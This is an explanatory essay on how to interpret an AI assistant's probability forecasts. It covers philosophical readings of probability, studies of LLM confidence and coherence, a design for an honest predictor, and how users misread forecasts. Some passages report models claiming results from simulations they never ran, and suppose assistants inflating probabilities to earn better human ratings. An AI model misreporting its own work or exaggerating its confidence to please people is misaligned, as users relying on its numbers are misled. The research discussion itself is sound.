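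The stored assessment might still not be an estimate of the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On a ten-step verbal scale, answers the model later gave were rated above answers it withheld more often than correct answers were rated above wrong ones. The gap was 5 to 26 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and question set. Correct answers were rated above wrong ones only 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The probabilities that the models gave to the answer options separated correct answers from wrong ones 62% to 80% of the time, and mostly did not track the later decision more closely than correctness.

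Those figures come from models that don't reason before answering, but Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models. The link to behavior also seems to be causal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) raised the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, and the model declined fewer questions. When they lowered the signal, the model declined more. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition calls for this kind of evidence.

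None of these experiments used forecasts, so the results don't transfer directly to the probability of an event. Still, a model that judges a trivia answer before anyone asks may well also form some estimate of the election before writing any digits. The finding about commitment may carry over too, which would be a bigger problem for the voter. Her assistant's 70% would then partly measure how willing it is to say "she will win", and training that rewards caution could lower the figure without any change in the evidence. Smolin and Wilder's results don't rule this out. They show that stated probabilities predict a model's decisions, but the probabilities would also do that if they measured readiness to commit.

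### Do the numbers fit together?

If a model has degrees of belief in the subjectivist's sense, its probabilities for related events should be coherent. Otherwise, a bookmaker could use them to guarantee a profit. Three studies from autumn 2026 checked for this coherence.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule known as the law of total probability. In the hospital's case, it requires the overall 3% chance of an outage to equal 10% × 20% (an attack and an outage) plus 90% × 1.1% (an outage without an attack). Potash gave seven models short sets of invented records. A typical set showed how often a news source had been right before, and the model had to work out whether the source was careful and whether its latest report was true. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the overall probability and for each of the parts, then measured the gap between the direct answer and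 the one calculated from the parts, in log-odds:

| Model | Average gap | Part that persists across wordings | 95% interval for that part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00–0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.10–0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.25 |
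| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15–0.48 |

A gap of 0.08 is the difference between 50% and 52%, or between 3% and 3.2%. A gap of 0.37 is the difference between 50% and 59%, or between 3% and 4.3%. (The persistent part can exceed the average because its formula gives extra weight to large gaps and it comes from a subset of the questions.)

The persistent part matters most for the subjective reading. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so it may have fairly coherent opinions that it expresses unsteadily. Gemini's gaps stayed away from zero however Potash worded the question, so averaging its answers over wordings would still give incoherent probabilities. On the simplest questions, where the records stated every probability and the model only had to calculate, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. But across all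 the questions that stated every probability, including ones about claims with several linked parts, DeepSeek's persistent gap was 0.36. Average gaps grew when the claim had several linked parts and the records used words like "usually". On the hardest questions of this kind, Haiku's average gap was 0.80, the difference between 50% and 69%. Evidence about a real election is more like the records in these questions than like records that state every probability.

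Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by trading $1 worth of tickets at a model's prices. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, which had to fall into one of four ranges. They asked about 14 events formed from these ranges, such as "in the second range" or "in the second or third", each in a separate conversation. In one example, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two together. The bookmaker buys a third of a $1 ticket on each range from the model, sells it a third of a ticket on the pair, and makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

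The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on five repeated tries 95% of the time, so its incoherence wasn't mainly random. But irrelevant remarks could increase it about tenfold. Some of the largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but their gut told them 70%. The 70% remark could have this effect by, for example, pulling the probabilities of an event and of its opposite both toward 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one message, the incoherence nearly vanished. They caution that their measure describes the models' responses, which may not correspond to anything one could call true beliefs.

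Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether three models' probabilities followed three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 100%, and a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. They used 10 sets of real forecasting questions for each rule, with questions such as whether the next Spider-Verse film will score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke most rules in more than half of the sets. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in only three of the 30 sets, and Gemma 4 did so in one.

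These counts may overstate the problem, because answers of 70% and 71% to two wordings of one question already allow a Dutch book. The low counts within a chat are also weaker evidence of degrees of belief than they seem. If a model's earlier answer of 70% for a candidate is still in the chat, the model only has to subtract to get 30% for her opponents. This shows that it can apply the rules of probability, but a model with no opinion about the candidate could do the same.

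### Whose belief is it?

The contrast between one chat and many raises the question of what holds the belief. It could be the model itself, meaning the fixed set of numbers, or *weights*, that training produced and every conversation shares. It could also be a single conversation, meaning the model together with the text it has read and written so far.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same evidence for each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same piece. The reasoning also affected decisions. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning somewhat predicted the model's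 decisions after a different piece, but they usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece. So a model seems to get a rough opinion from its weights and then develop it differently in each conversation.

The opinion can also change during the conversation. One argument in "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" starts from the premise that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights stay the same during use, so if the candidate withdraws this morning, the model can learn of it only within a conversation. Filbry and colleagues tested how well models revise their probabilities by asking them to identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. The models revised badly without written reasoning, but with it Gemma 4 did about as well as an exact calculation in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required a simulation,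 models sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code.

A persona is a third candidate. If the voter tells the assistant to think like a superforecaster and its answer drops from 70% to 62%, the 62% could be the model's more careful opinion or its guess at what such a person would say. A lawyer can similarly estimate how a skeptical juror will see the case without sharing the juror's view. One could find out by running Smolin and Wilder's test with and without the persona. If the assistant also accepts and declines bets as if the chance were 62%, but only while playing the part, an interpretationist would assign the belief to the persona. Smolin and Wilder's experiment varied the reasoning but did not test personas.

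The last candidate is an average over many runs. It is steadier than any single run and often a better forecast, but it can be a figure that no run would give, as when runs at 50% and 90% average to 70%. Somebody also has to decide which runs to include. An average over neutral questions may differ from one that includes questions from users who mention their optimism, and an average over English questions may differ from one that also covers Chinese. This is much like choosing a reference class, and the model's weights don't determine which set of prompts to use.

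In the voter's case, the degree of belief is most naturally attributed to the chat. The 70% will probably be consistent with the other answers she gets there, and it can change if she supplies evidence. But the belief starts with her question and lasts only as long as the chat, and a neighbor who asks the same thing might get 60%. The hospital manager can check how much the answers vary by asking about the outage in several new chats. If they range from 1% to 8%, each chat may have a degree of belief, but the model they share has nothing as definite as 3%.

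## Can the number be what the evidence supports?

On the logical reading, the voter's 70% is about the evidence, not the assistant, so nobody has to decide whether the model, the chat or a persona holds the belief. An assistant without beliefs could still give the right figure, just as a calculator can give the right sum. Two competent judges with the same evidence should give the same figure.

The economist John Maynard Keynes worked out this reading in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits him with the first clear and systematic case for it, though a few earlier philosophers had similar ideas. Keynes treated probability as a weaker form of logical implication. If every candidate with a 20-point lead wins, and a particular candidate has a 20-point lead, it follows that she will win. If most such candidates win, her victory follows only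 to some degree, and that degree is its probability given this evidence. Keynes wrote that "A proposition is not probable because we think it so" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*). Once we specify the evidence, the probability does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The right number can change when the evidence does. The encyclopedia's example is a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. On that evidence the probability of heads is 50%, although the coin can only land one way. Someone who then sees a head on one side should say 100%, but 50% was correct on the earlier evidence. Likewise, 70% can't be a propensity once voting ends, but the last polls can still support her victory to degree 0.7.

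Keynes thought that people could see how strongly evidence supports a conclusion by a kind of logical intuition. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive any such relation and would need an argument to believe in it. Keynes also denied that every probability has a number. He thought that some probabilities can't even be ranked against others, and that we get numbers only where we can divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. (He treated the amount of evidence, which he called its weight, as a separate matter.) Polls don't divide an election into equally probable alternatives, so on Keynes's version of the reading, 70% may be more precise than anything the evidence supports.

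### Counting in years and counting in months

To find equally probable alternatives, Keynes relied on what he named the *principle of indifference*: if we know of no reason to favor one alternative over another, they are equally probable. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used the same idea a century earlier. His *rule of succession* says that after N successes in a row and no failures, the probability of another success is

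(N + 1) / (N + 2).

The rule follows if we treat every underlying success rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable beforehand and then update on what happens.

Suppose an assistant knows only how long a hospital's records system has run without a major outage, and count each clear year as a success. A brand-new system has no successes yet, and the chance of an outage next year is 50%. After ten clear years, the chance of another is 11/12, so the chance of an outage is 8.3%.

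But nothing in the evidence says to count in years. If we count in months, the chance that a new system's first month is clear is 1/2. If it is, the chance for the second month is 2/3, and so on up to 12/13 for the twelfth. Multiplying these gives a 1/13 chance of a clear year, so the chance of an outage is now 12/13, or 92%. In general, after n clear periods, the chance of at least one outage in the next m periods is m / (n + m + 1). The chance of an outage next year is then:

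| Clear years so far | Counting in years | Counting in months | Counting in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The columns differ because they start from different assumptions. If every monthly risk from 0% to 100% is equally probable, the yearly risk has a 94% chance of being above 50%. If every yearly risk is equally probable instead, that chance is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally probable, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

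The choice of unit soon matters little as evidence accumulates. After ten years without an outage, the answers differ by less than one percentage point. With the regulator's 30 outages in 1,000 hospital-years, a version of the rule that allows for failures gives 3.1% whether we count in years or in months. The manager can ignore the problem, but someone asking about an unprecedented event can't, because they have only the first row of the table.

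To avoid such puzzles, Keynes restricted the principle to alternatives that we can't split into further possible alternatives. Without this restriction, if we know nothing about the color of a book's cover, we seem to have no reason to favor "red" over "not red", so each gets 50%. The same argument gives 50% to green and 50% to blue, for a total of 150%. The restriction rules this out because "not red" covers blue, green and other colors. Likewise, a voter who knows only that three candidates are running should start from 1/3 for each candidate, even though each either wins or doesn't. But any range of outage risks can be split into smaller ranges without end, so the restricted principle can't give a number for the new system.

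### Carnap and the choice of language

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to replace intuition with calculation. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he used a simple formal language that has names for things and words for their properties. He listed every complete description of the world in that language and gave each a weight. The support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is then the total weight of the descriptions in which both are true, divided by the total weight of those in which e is true.

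If each of three years is either clear or not, there are eight possible histories. If each history gets a weight of 1/8, a clear first year leaves the chance of a clear third year at 1/2, so we can never learn from past years. Carnap preferred to group the histories by their number of clear years, give each of the four groups a weight of 1/4, and divide that weight equally within the group. The history with three clear years then gets 1/4, and each of the three histories with exactly two gets 1/12. The first year is clear in histories with a total weight of 1/2, and the first and third years are both clear in histories with a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. So a clear first year supports a clear third year to degree (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, the same answer as Laplace's rule with N = 1.

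Infinitely many other weightings also allow learning. Carnap defended his as simple and natural, but later he treated it as one of a whole continuum. Suppose there are k types of case, and s_j of the s cases so far were of type j. The probability that the next case is of type j is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly we learn. With two types, "outage" and "clear", and ten clear years, the chance of an outage is 4.5% if λ is 1, 8.3% if λ is 2 (Laplace's rule) and 33% if λ is 20. The prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions corresponds to λ = 1. Carnap's axioms allow all of these values.

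The answer also depends on the words in the language. Suppose we split "outage" into three types, outages from attacks, from hardware and from software, and keep "clear" as the fourth. Carnap's original weighting sets λ equal to the number of types, so λ is now four. The chance of any kind of outage is then 75% with no data and 3/14, or 21%, after ten clear years. With only "outage" and "clear", it was 8.3% after the same ten years, so the difference comes entirely from the added vocabulary. Ten years of data nearly closed the gap between years and months, but they leave a large gap here.

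The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a more extreme case. To adapt it to the hospital, suppose next year is 2027, and call a year "steady" if it is before 2027 and clear, or is 2027 or later and has an outage. All ten past years were clear, so they were also steady. If we classify years by whether they are "steady" instead of "clear", Laplace's rule gives an 11/12 chance that next year will be steady, which means a 92% chance of an outage. Carnap answered that inductive logic should use only properties we can define without mentioning particular times or places. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with "steady" would have to mention a date to define "clear". Carnap's answer still seems good enough to exclude "steady", but it doesn't help us choose between two types of year and four, because all of those are ordinary properties.

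### Objective Bayesians

Bayesians start with a prior and update it as they learn. Subjectivists accept any coherent prior, but objective Bayesians think the evidence, or the lack of it, should also determine the prior.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the probabilities that agree with what we know and assume as little else as possible. He measured this by *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the probabilities are most evenly spread. Suppose the evidence puts the candidate at 70% and doesn't distinguish between her two rivals. Splitting the remaining 30% evenly gives an entropy of 0.82, while splitting it into 25% and 5% gives 0.75, so Jaynes would choose the even split.

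For cases like the cube factory, he added a second requirement, that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. In 1968 he applied it to events that happen at an unknown rate. If we don't know even the rough scale of the rate, our prior shouldn't depend on whether we measure it per month or per year. The only priors that meet this condition treat all scales alike, so a rate between once in 10 years and once in 100 years is as probable as one between once in 100 and once in 1,000. With 30 outages in 1,000 hospital-years, such a prior gives a 3.0% chance of an outage next year, whatever the unit.

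This is progress because we no longer have to choose a unit, but it fails when there is no precedent. If no outage has ever happened, the calculation favors lower rates without limit, and it gives an answer only if somebody sets a minimum. After ten years without an outage, a minimum rate of once in 1,000 years gives a probability of 2.3%, and a minimum of once in a million years gives 0.9%. As with the unit, the evidence doesn't determine which minimum to choose.

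Jon Williamson, an objective Bayesian, holds a more recent version of the view. *Philosophies of Probability* (Williamson, 2005) outlines the position and the challenges it faces. He holds that our probabilities should match the frequencies we know about and otherwise be as even as the evidence permits. He accepts that they may depend on our language, and has argued that a language carries information because people invent words for distinctions that matter. This is plausible, but it is hard to see why having words for three causes of outages should raise the risk of an outage, after ten years without one, from 8.3% to 21%.

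Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), assumes a measure of how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation, without deriving it from symmetry or giving a formula for it. A hypothesis's *evidential probability* is then its probability given everything one knows. Nobody can know something false, so on this view a false claim can't be evidence. Suppose an assistant reads a false report that the candidate's main rival has withdrawn, and raises the candidate's chance of winning to 95%. The evidence was only that a site had published the report, which may have supported a much smaller increase. The assistant's number can therefore be wrong in a clear sense, even if the candidate wins. But without a formula for the initial plausibilities, two people who know the same things may have no way to settle a disagreement about them.

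### Does the evidence allow only one number?

Some philosophers think that a body of evidence always makes exactly one attitude to a question rational. They call this view *uniqueness* and its denial *permissivism*. The strict logical reading requires uniqueness, because without it there is no single degree to which the polls support the candidate.

Roger White defended uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes only one opinion rational, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the same polls made it rational either to believe that a candidate will win or to believe that she won't. A pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random would then leave us with an equally rational opinion, and White asks what the point of studying the polls would be. We don't think the pill is as good a way to reach the truth, so we seem to assume that the evidence supports one belief over the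 other.

Thomas Kelly replied in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably weigh these aims differently. A cautious person may wait for more evidence before believing that a candidate will win, while a bolder one believes it now. This argument works better for yes-or-no beliefs than for percentages. If the evidence supports her victory to degree 0.7, someone who minimizes the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome should say 70%, and it is unclear why caution should lead anyone to say 60% instead. Kelly also argued that the finer the distinctions between attitudes, the harder it is to believe that only one is rational, and this point applies more directly to an AI's forecasts. For example, few people would insist that the polls make 70% rational and 69% irrational.

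In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield responds to the pill example by arguing that people reason by different standards, such as how much weight they give to simple explanations, and that each person can reasonably regard their own standards as the best guide to the truth. Someone who trusts their own standards has a good reason to refuse the pill, since it might leave them with an opinion those standards don't support, but they can still admit that other standards are rational.

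That seems to successfully defend the person doing the reasoning. It doesn't help a voter who gets 70% from one assistant and 55% from another, because each figure may be right by the standards of the assistant that gave it. To choose between them, she would have to ask which standards have worked better in past elections, and that means using the track-record reading.

The evidence probably narrows the probability more in some cases than in others. For the hospital, where the regulator's records are available, it is hard to find a sensible method that gives a figure far from 3% without using further facts about that hospital. For a new system with no records, applying the same principle in different natural ways gave both 50% and 92%.

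### Two numbers for one question

On the logical reading, when two AI forecasts differ, it makes sense to ask first whether they rest on the same evidence. On the question about halving colds, FutureSearch's system gave 7% and the system from the second company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. Astral Codex Ten also asked both systems whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's 2.2%.

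Preseen and FutureSearch differ much more on the treaty than on colds when their forecasts are compared by odds. Preseen's odds were about 2.2 times FutureSearch's on the treaty and 1.3 times on colds, although the gap in percentage points was smaller on the treaty (1.2 versus 1.8). This fits the idea that forecasts vary more where there is less precedent, though two questions are far too few to establish it. Many drugs and vaccines have failed or succeeded before, but no treaty has relied on checks like these.

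The two systems ran their own searches, so each number may correctly reflect the evidence that system found. Or they may have found much the same material and judged it differently. A tester could check by giving both systems the same documents, turning off their search tools and asking again. Any remaining gap would come from how they weigh evidence or from what their models learned in training.

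The blog's author didn't accept the treaty figures. His political allies are putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he suspected that nobody had tested the systems on a question like this. He also noted that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, which is a reason to doubt the systems' skill. But to show that 1% is wrong on the logical reading, he would have to name evidence that the systems missed or misjudged.

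Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the journalist David Wheeler asked ten chatbots who would win each chamber of Congress, and he varied the evidence they could use (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). He first told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and all ten picked the Democrats for both the House and the Senate. He then asked again, telling them not to use polls, markets or forecasts. All ten still picked the Democrats for the House, with probabilities of 68% to 92%. For the Senate, six (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Meta's chatbot) switched to the Republicans, with probabilities of 55% to 65%.

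On the logical reading, the six chatbots didn't contradict themselves. Their second answers rested mostly on the Senate map, where the Democrats needed a net gain of four seats and most of the Republican seats at stake were in safe states. Wheeler reports that with the polls and markets, the Democrats' chance was 62% to 65%. A chatbot that moved from 40% to 64% for the Democrats on seeing that material treated it as about 2.7 times as likely if they were going to win as if they weren't. A voter could ask whether 2.7 is reasonable, given how far off Senate polls have been, and this is easier to argue about than a bare 64%.

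The test was informal and didn't control the evidence well. Meta's chatbot argued from the 2024 Senate map, so it was wrong about which seats were at stake. Perplexity's still had live figures and picked the Republicans anyway. The ban also couldn't remove what the models had learned in training. The other four chatbots (Claude, Kimi, Mistral and Qwen) stayed with the Democrats under the same instructions. This disagreement could support permissivism only if the chatbots had the same evidence, and we can't tell whether they did because nobody can list what information each model had about American politics.

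Wheeler also saw that the agreement in the first round meant little, because all ten chatbots were reading the same few sites. Other methods gave different figures even with current information. *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model* (Tully, 2026), published in Fortune on October 31, reported that a model by the data scientist Thomas Miller gave the Republicans one chance in six of keeping the Senate, which leaves the Democrats about 83%. The gap between 83% and 64% may be due partly to twelve more days of news and partly to the method, but a voter can't tell from the percentages alone how much each contributed.

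### A predictor built to follow the evidence

LawZero, a nonprofit organization led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to design a system whose answers would fit the logical reading. It calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the number that the system should give for a statement y in a context x:

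P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here P_0 is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations. P_n, the probability after accounting for the data, is the *posterior*. If two copies of the system have the same prior and the same data, they have the same right answer and any disagreement is a computing error, but we couldn't say this of the chatbots in Wheeler's test.

The design starts with a dataset that records direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. Almost everything else enters as a claim, with its source and date. If a news site reports that the hospital's software supplier will stop issuing security updates in March, the dataset records only that the site reported it. This resembles Timothy Williamson's point about false reports, since even a false article is good evidence that somebody published it.

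A neural network called the *Predictor* then learns to estimate the posterior. It can answer a question directly or use a second trained component, the *Explainer*, which suggests hidden facts that may be relevant to the answer. For the hospital, the Explainer might suggest "criminals attack the network next year". The Predictor estimates a 10% chance of an attack, and a 20% chance of an outage if there is one and 1.1% if there isn't. The system samples many such cases, with an attack in about a tenth of them, and averages the outage probabilities to get 3%. It can return the suggested facts with the number, so the manager would see part of the reasoning.

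Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect accurate answers. When the data contain a claim, the Explainer's suggestions must include the possibility that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to learn about the world as well as about what people say. One fact, such as the end of security updates, can explain many separate reports, and theories that explain many observations with few assumptions get higher posterior probability. The training objective reaches its minimum only when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, so more computing power should bring it closer. They also argue that confident mistakes, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, should become rare.

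The argument for honesty is that nothing in training rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers often train chatbots, by contrast, on human ratings, which can favor answers that people like to hear. Alur and colleagues suspected that such ratings push forecasts toward 50%. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it follows from the prior, the data and the type of model, and they allow that an honest answer may be mistaken.

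Elections raise a further problem because a published forecast can change the result. If voters hear that a candidate has a 95% chance, some of her supporters may stay at home. The design treats the release of a forecast as one more event whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The system then searches for a figure that would still be its prediction after people have heard it. There may be several such figures or none, and the surrounding software has to choose by rules people can inspect.

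The argument for accuracy is weaker than its mathematical form suggests. The proof that confident mistakes become rare assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, which is the main thing a skeptic would doubt. The paper also states what sorting facts from claims has to achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. The paper offers a design with conditional guarantees, and forecasts from a trained system would be much better evidence.

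Even a perfect Predictor would depend on its prior. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral one, and suggest favoring causal theories with short descriptions. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), explains that a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it "in some chosen language". It calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open. This is Carnap's problem again, although the language is now rich enough to express any scientific theory.

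Suppose there are only two theories about the hospital, one on which the yearly risk of an outage is 1% and one on which it is 20%, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability. If the low-risk theory is three bits shorter, it starts out eight times as probable as the other, and the chance of an outage next year is 3.1%. If the theories are written in another language, the high-risk one might be three bits shorter, and the same rule would then give a chance of 17.9%.

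For the hospital, the two answers would gradually move closer with experience, reaching 1.0% and 2.9% after 20 clear years. A treaty that relies on cryptographic checks has no such record. Two Predictors with the same data but different description languages could give quite different chances for the treaty, even if both used the evidence exactly as their designers intended.

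## What do users take the number to mean, and when should they adopt it?

Most people see the probability of a single event in a weather forecast long before they ask an AI assistant for one. American media have reported chances of rain since 1965, and many people still misunderstand them. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether a 30% chance of rain means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

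When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days with that forecast. About two thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it would rain 30% of the time, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". People who think the number refers to a share of the time or the region assume that it will rain, and take the forecast to describe how long or where. Several others thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

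Official explanations didn't always help. The Dutch weather service said on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but in the table that followed, a higher percentage meant rain in more places.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings of probabilities to a missing reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he switched to "three to five out of every ten people", patients seemed less anxious.

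This remedy suits a drug that thousands of people have taken. For an election, the equivalent would be "if we held this election 1,000 times, she would win 700". People may find that easier to follow, but the 1,000 elections are imaginary, so the sentence has all the problems of a hypothetical frequency.

A later German survey found even more confusion. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 people. Only 23% chose the official answer, while 47% thought it would rain in 30% of the area. Among 144 trained staff of the German weather service, 77% chose the official answer.

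The official answer changed between the two surveys. In 2002 it was rain on 30% of "days like tomorrow", which is a frequency reading. In the German survey it was rain on 30% of the days "for which this forecast is issued", which is a track-record reading. Neither survey included an answer about the forecaster's degree of belief or the support from the evidence. So the surveys show that many people don't take 30% as the chance that it rains at all, but we can't tell from them which of the four readings people prefer.

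The confusion may not matter much for rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose days, 54% among those who chose time and 51% among those who chose region.

### Mistaking a chance of winning for something else

Voters can mistake a candidate's chance of winning for the candidate's share of the vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports an experiment with 4,151 members of an American survey panel in which roughly one in ten made this mistake, while hardly anyone mistook the vote share for the chance of winning.

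A candidate's chance of winning can be far from her expected vote share. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% of the two-party vote, with a standard error of 2 points. A tie is one standard error below that estimate, and a normally distributed quantity falls more than one standard error below its mean only 16% of the time, so she has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. Reporters would traditionally have called the same race a dead heat. A voter who hears "84%" and expects a landslide has misunderstood the race, even if they know that the number isn't a vote share.

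Gelman also discusses experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who showed 1,163 people a forecast of the 2016 presidential election. Those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning guessed on average that she would get 60.5% of the vote, but the forecast was 52.6%. Those who saw the vote share underestimated her forecast chance of winning. An assistant could prevent some of these errors by stating both numbers.

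Researchers disagree about whether these misreadings keep people from voting. In Westwood and colleagues' simulated election game, players voted less often as the stated chance moved away from 50%, but forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. Intentions are a weak test because 93% of respondents in Westwood and colleagues' survey said they would vote anyway. The game is also a weak test because real voters hear about an election from many sources.

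People also commonly treat a high probability as a prediction that the event will happen. Westwood and colleagues, citing earlier work by the psychologist Gideon Keren, suggest that this habit may explain why so many people said the forecasters "got it wrong" in 2016. In experiments published in 2001, Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that lay people tend to prefer forecasts such as 90% to forecasts such as 70% because the higher figure sounds more definite, and that they could prefer it even when the lower figure was better calibrated. If AI users share this preference, an assistant trained on their ratings could earn better ratings by exaggerating its probabilities.

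Some evidence also supports Chugg and Masrani's complaint that 50% can mean "no idea". When Fleischhut and colleagues asked how often thunderstorm forecasts turn out to be false alarms, far more people answered 50% than 40% or 60%. They estimate from the size of this excess that about 14% of respondents may have meant "I don't know".

The wording around the number also affects how users interpret it. In a series of studies published in 2016, Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle found that people tend to say "I'm 70% sure" when they think the answer is knowable but they lack some of the knowledge, and "there's a 70% chance" when they think the outcome is partly random. Listeners infer from the first phrase that the speaker has thought about this particular case, and from the second that the speaker has considered how often such things happen. An assistant that switches between the two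 phrases may therefore lead users to read the same 70% as a subjective judgment in one sentence and a frequency in the next.

Replacing the number with words makes the message vaguer. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages read AI-written answers containing phrases that expressed different degrees of confidence. They gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean. The average range in English ran from 39% to 61%, and the ranges in the other languages were about as wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least confident phrases than most others did, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident ones.

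### What people make of an AI's percentage

Nobody seems to have asked users which of the four readings they give to an AI's forecast of an event. The nearest evidence is about an AI's confidence in its answers. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that answered a medical question and displayed its confidence, for example as "85%". Some took this as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between readings during the interview.

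Eight people are too few to establish how common each reading is, but they show that the confusion exists. It looks familiar, because reading 85% as a share of the answer is much like reading 30% as a share of the region.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related claim about human experts, namely the researchers and investors who give a probability that AI destroys humanity. It argues that such a figure only measures the speaker's confidence, while the average television viewer takes it as an estimate of how likely the event is. That guess about viewers is plausible, but the essay cites no survey. The viewer's reading also isn't obviously a mistake, since a speaker who sincerely says "50%" is estimating how likely the event is. But viewers would be wrong to assume that the estimate rests on a good track record or on agreed evidence.

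We infer from this, though no study has confirmed it, that users read AI forecasts in several incompatible ways, and that some voters would mistake a 70% chance of winning for 70% of the vote. Users may also need the number to be something other than what they say it is. If a voter uses the 70% to decide whether to volunteer, her decision is good only if events like this one happen about 70% of the time when the assistant gives them a 70% chance. She is relying on the assistant's track record, even if she has never thought about calibration.

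### Do people rely on AI when they should?

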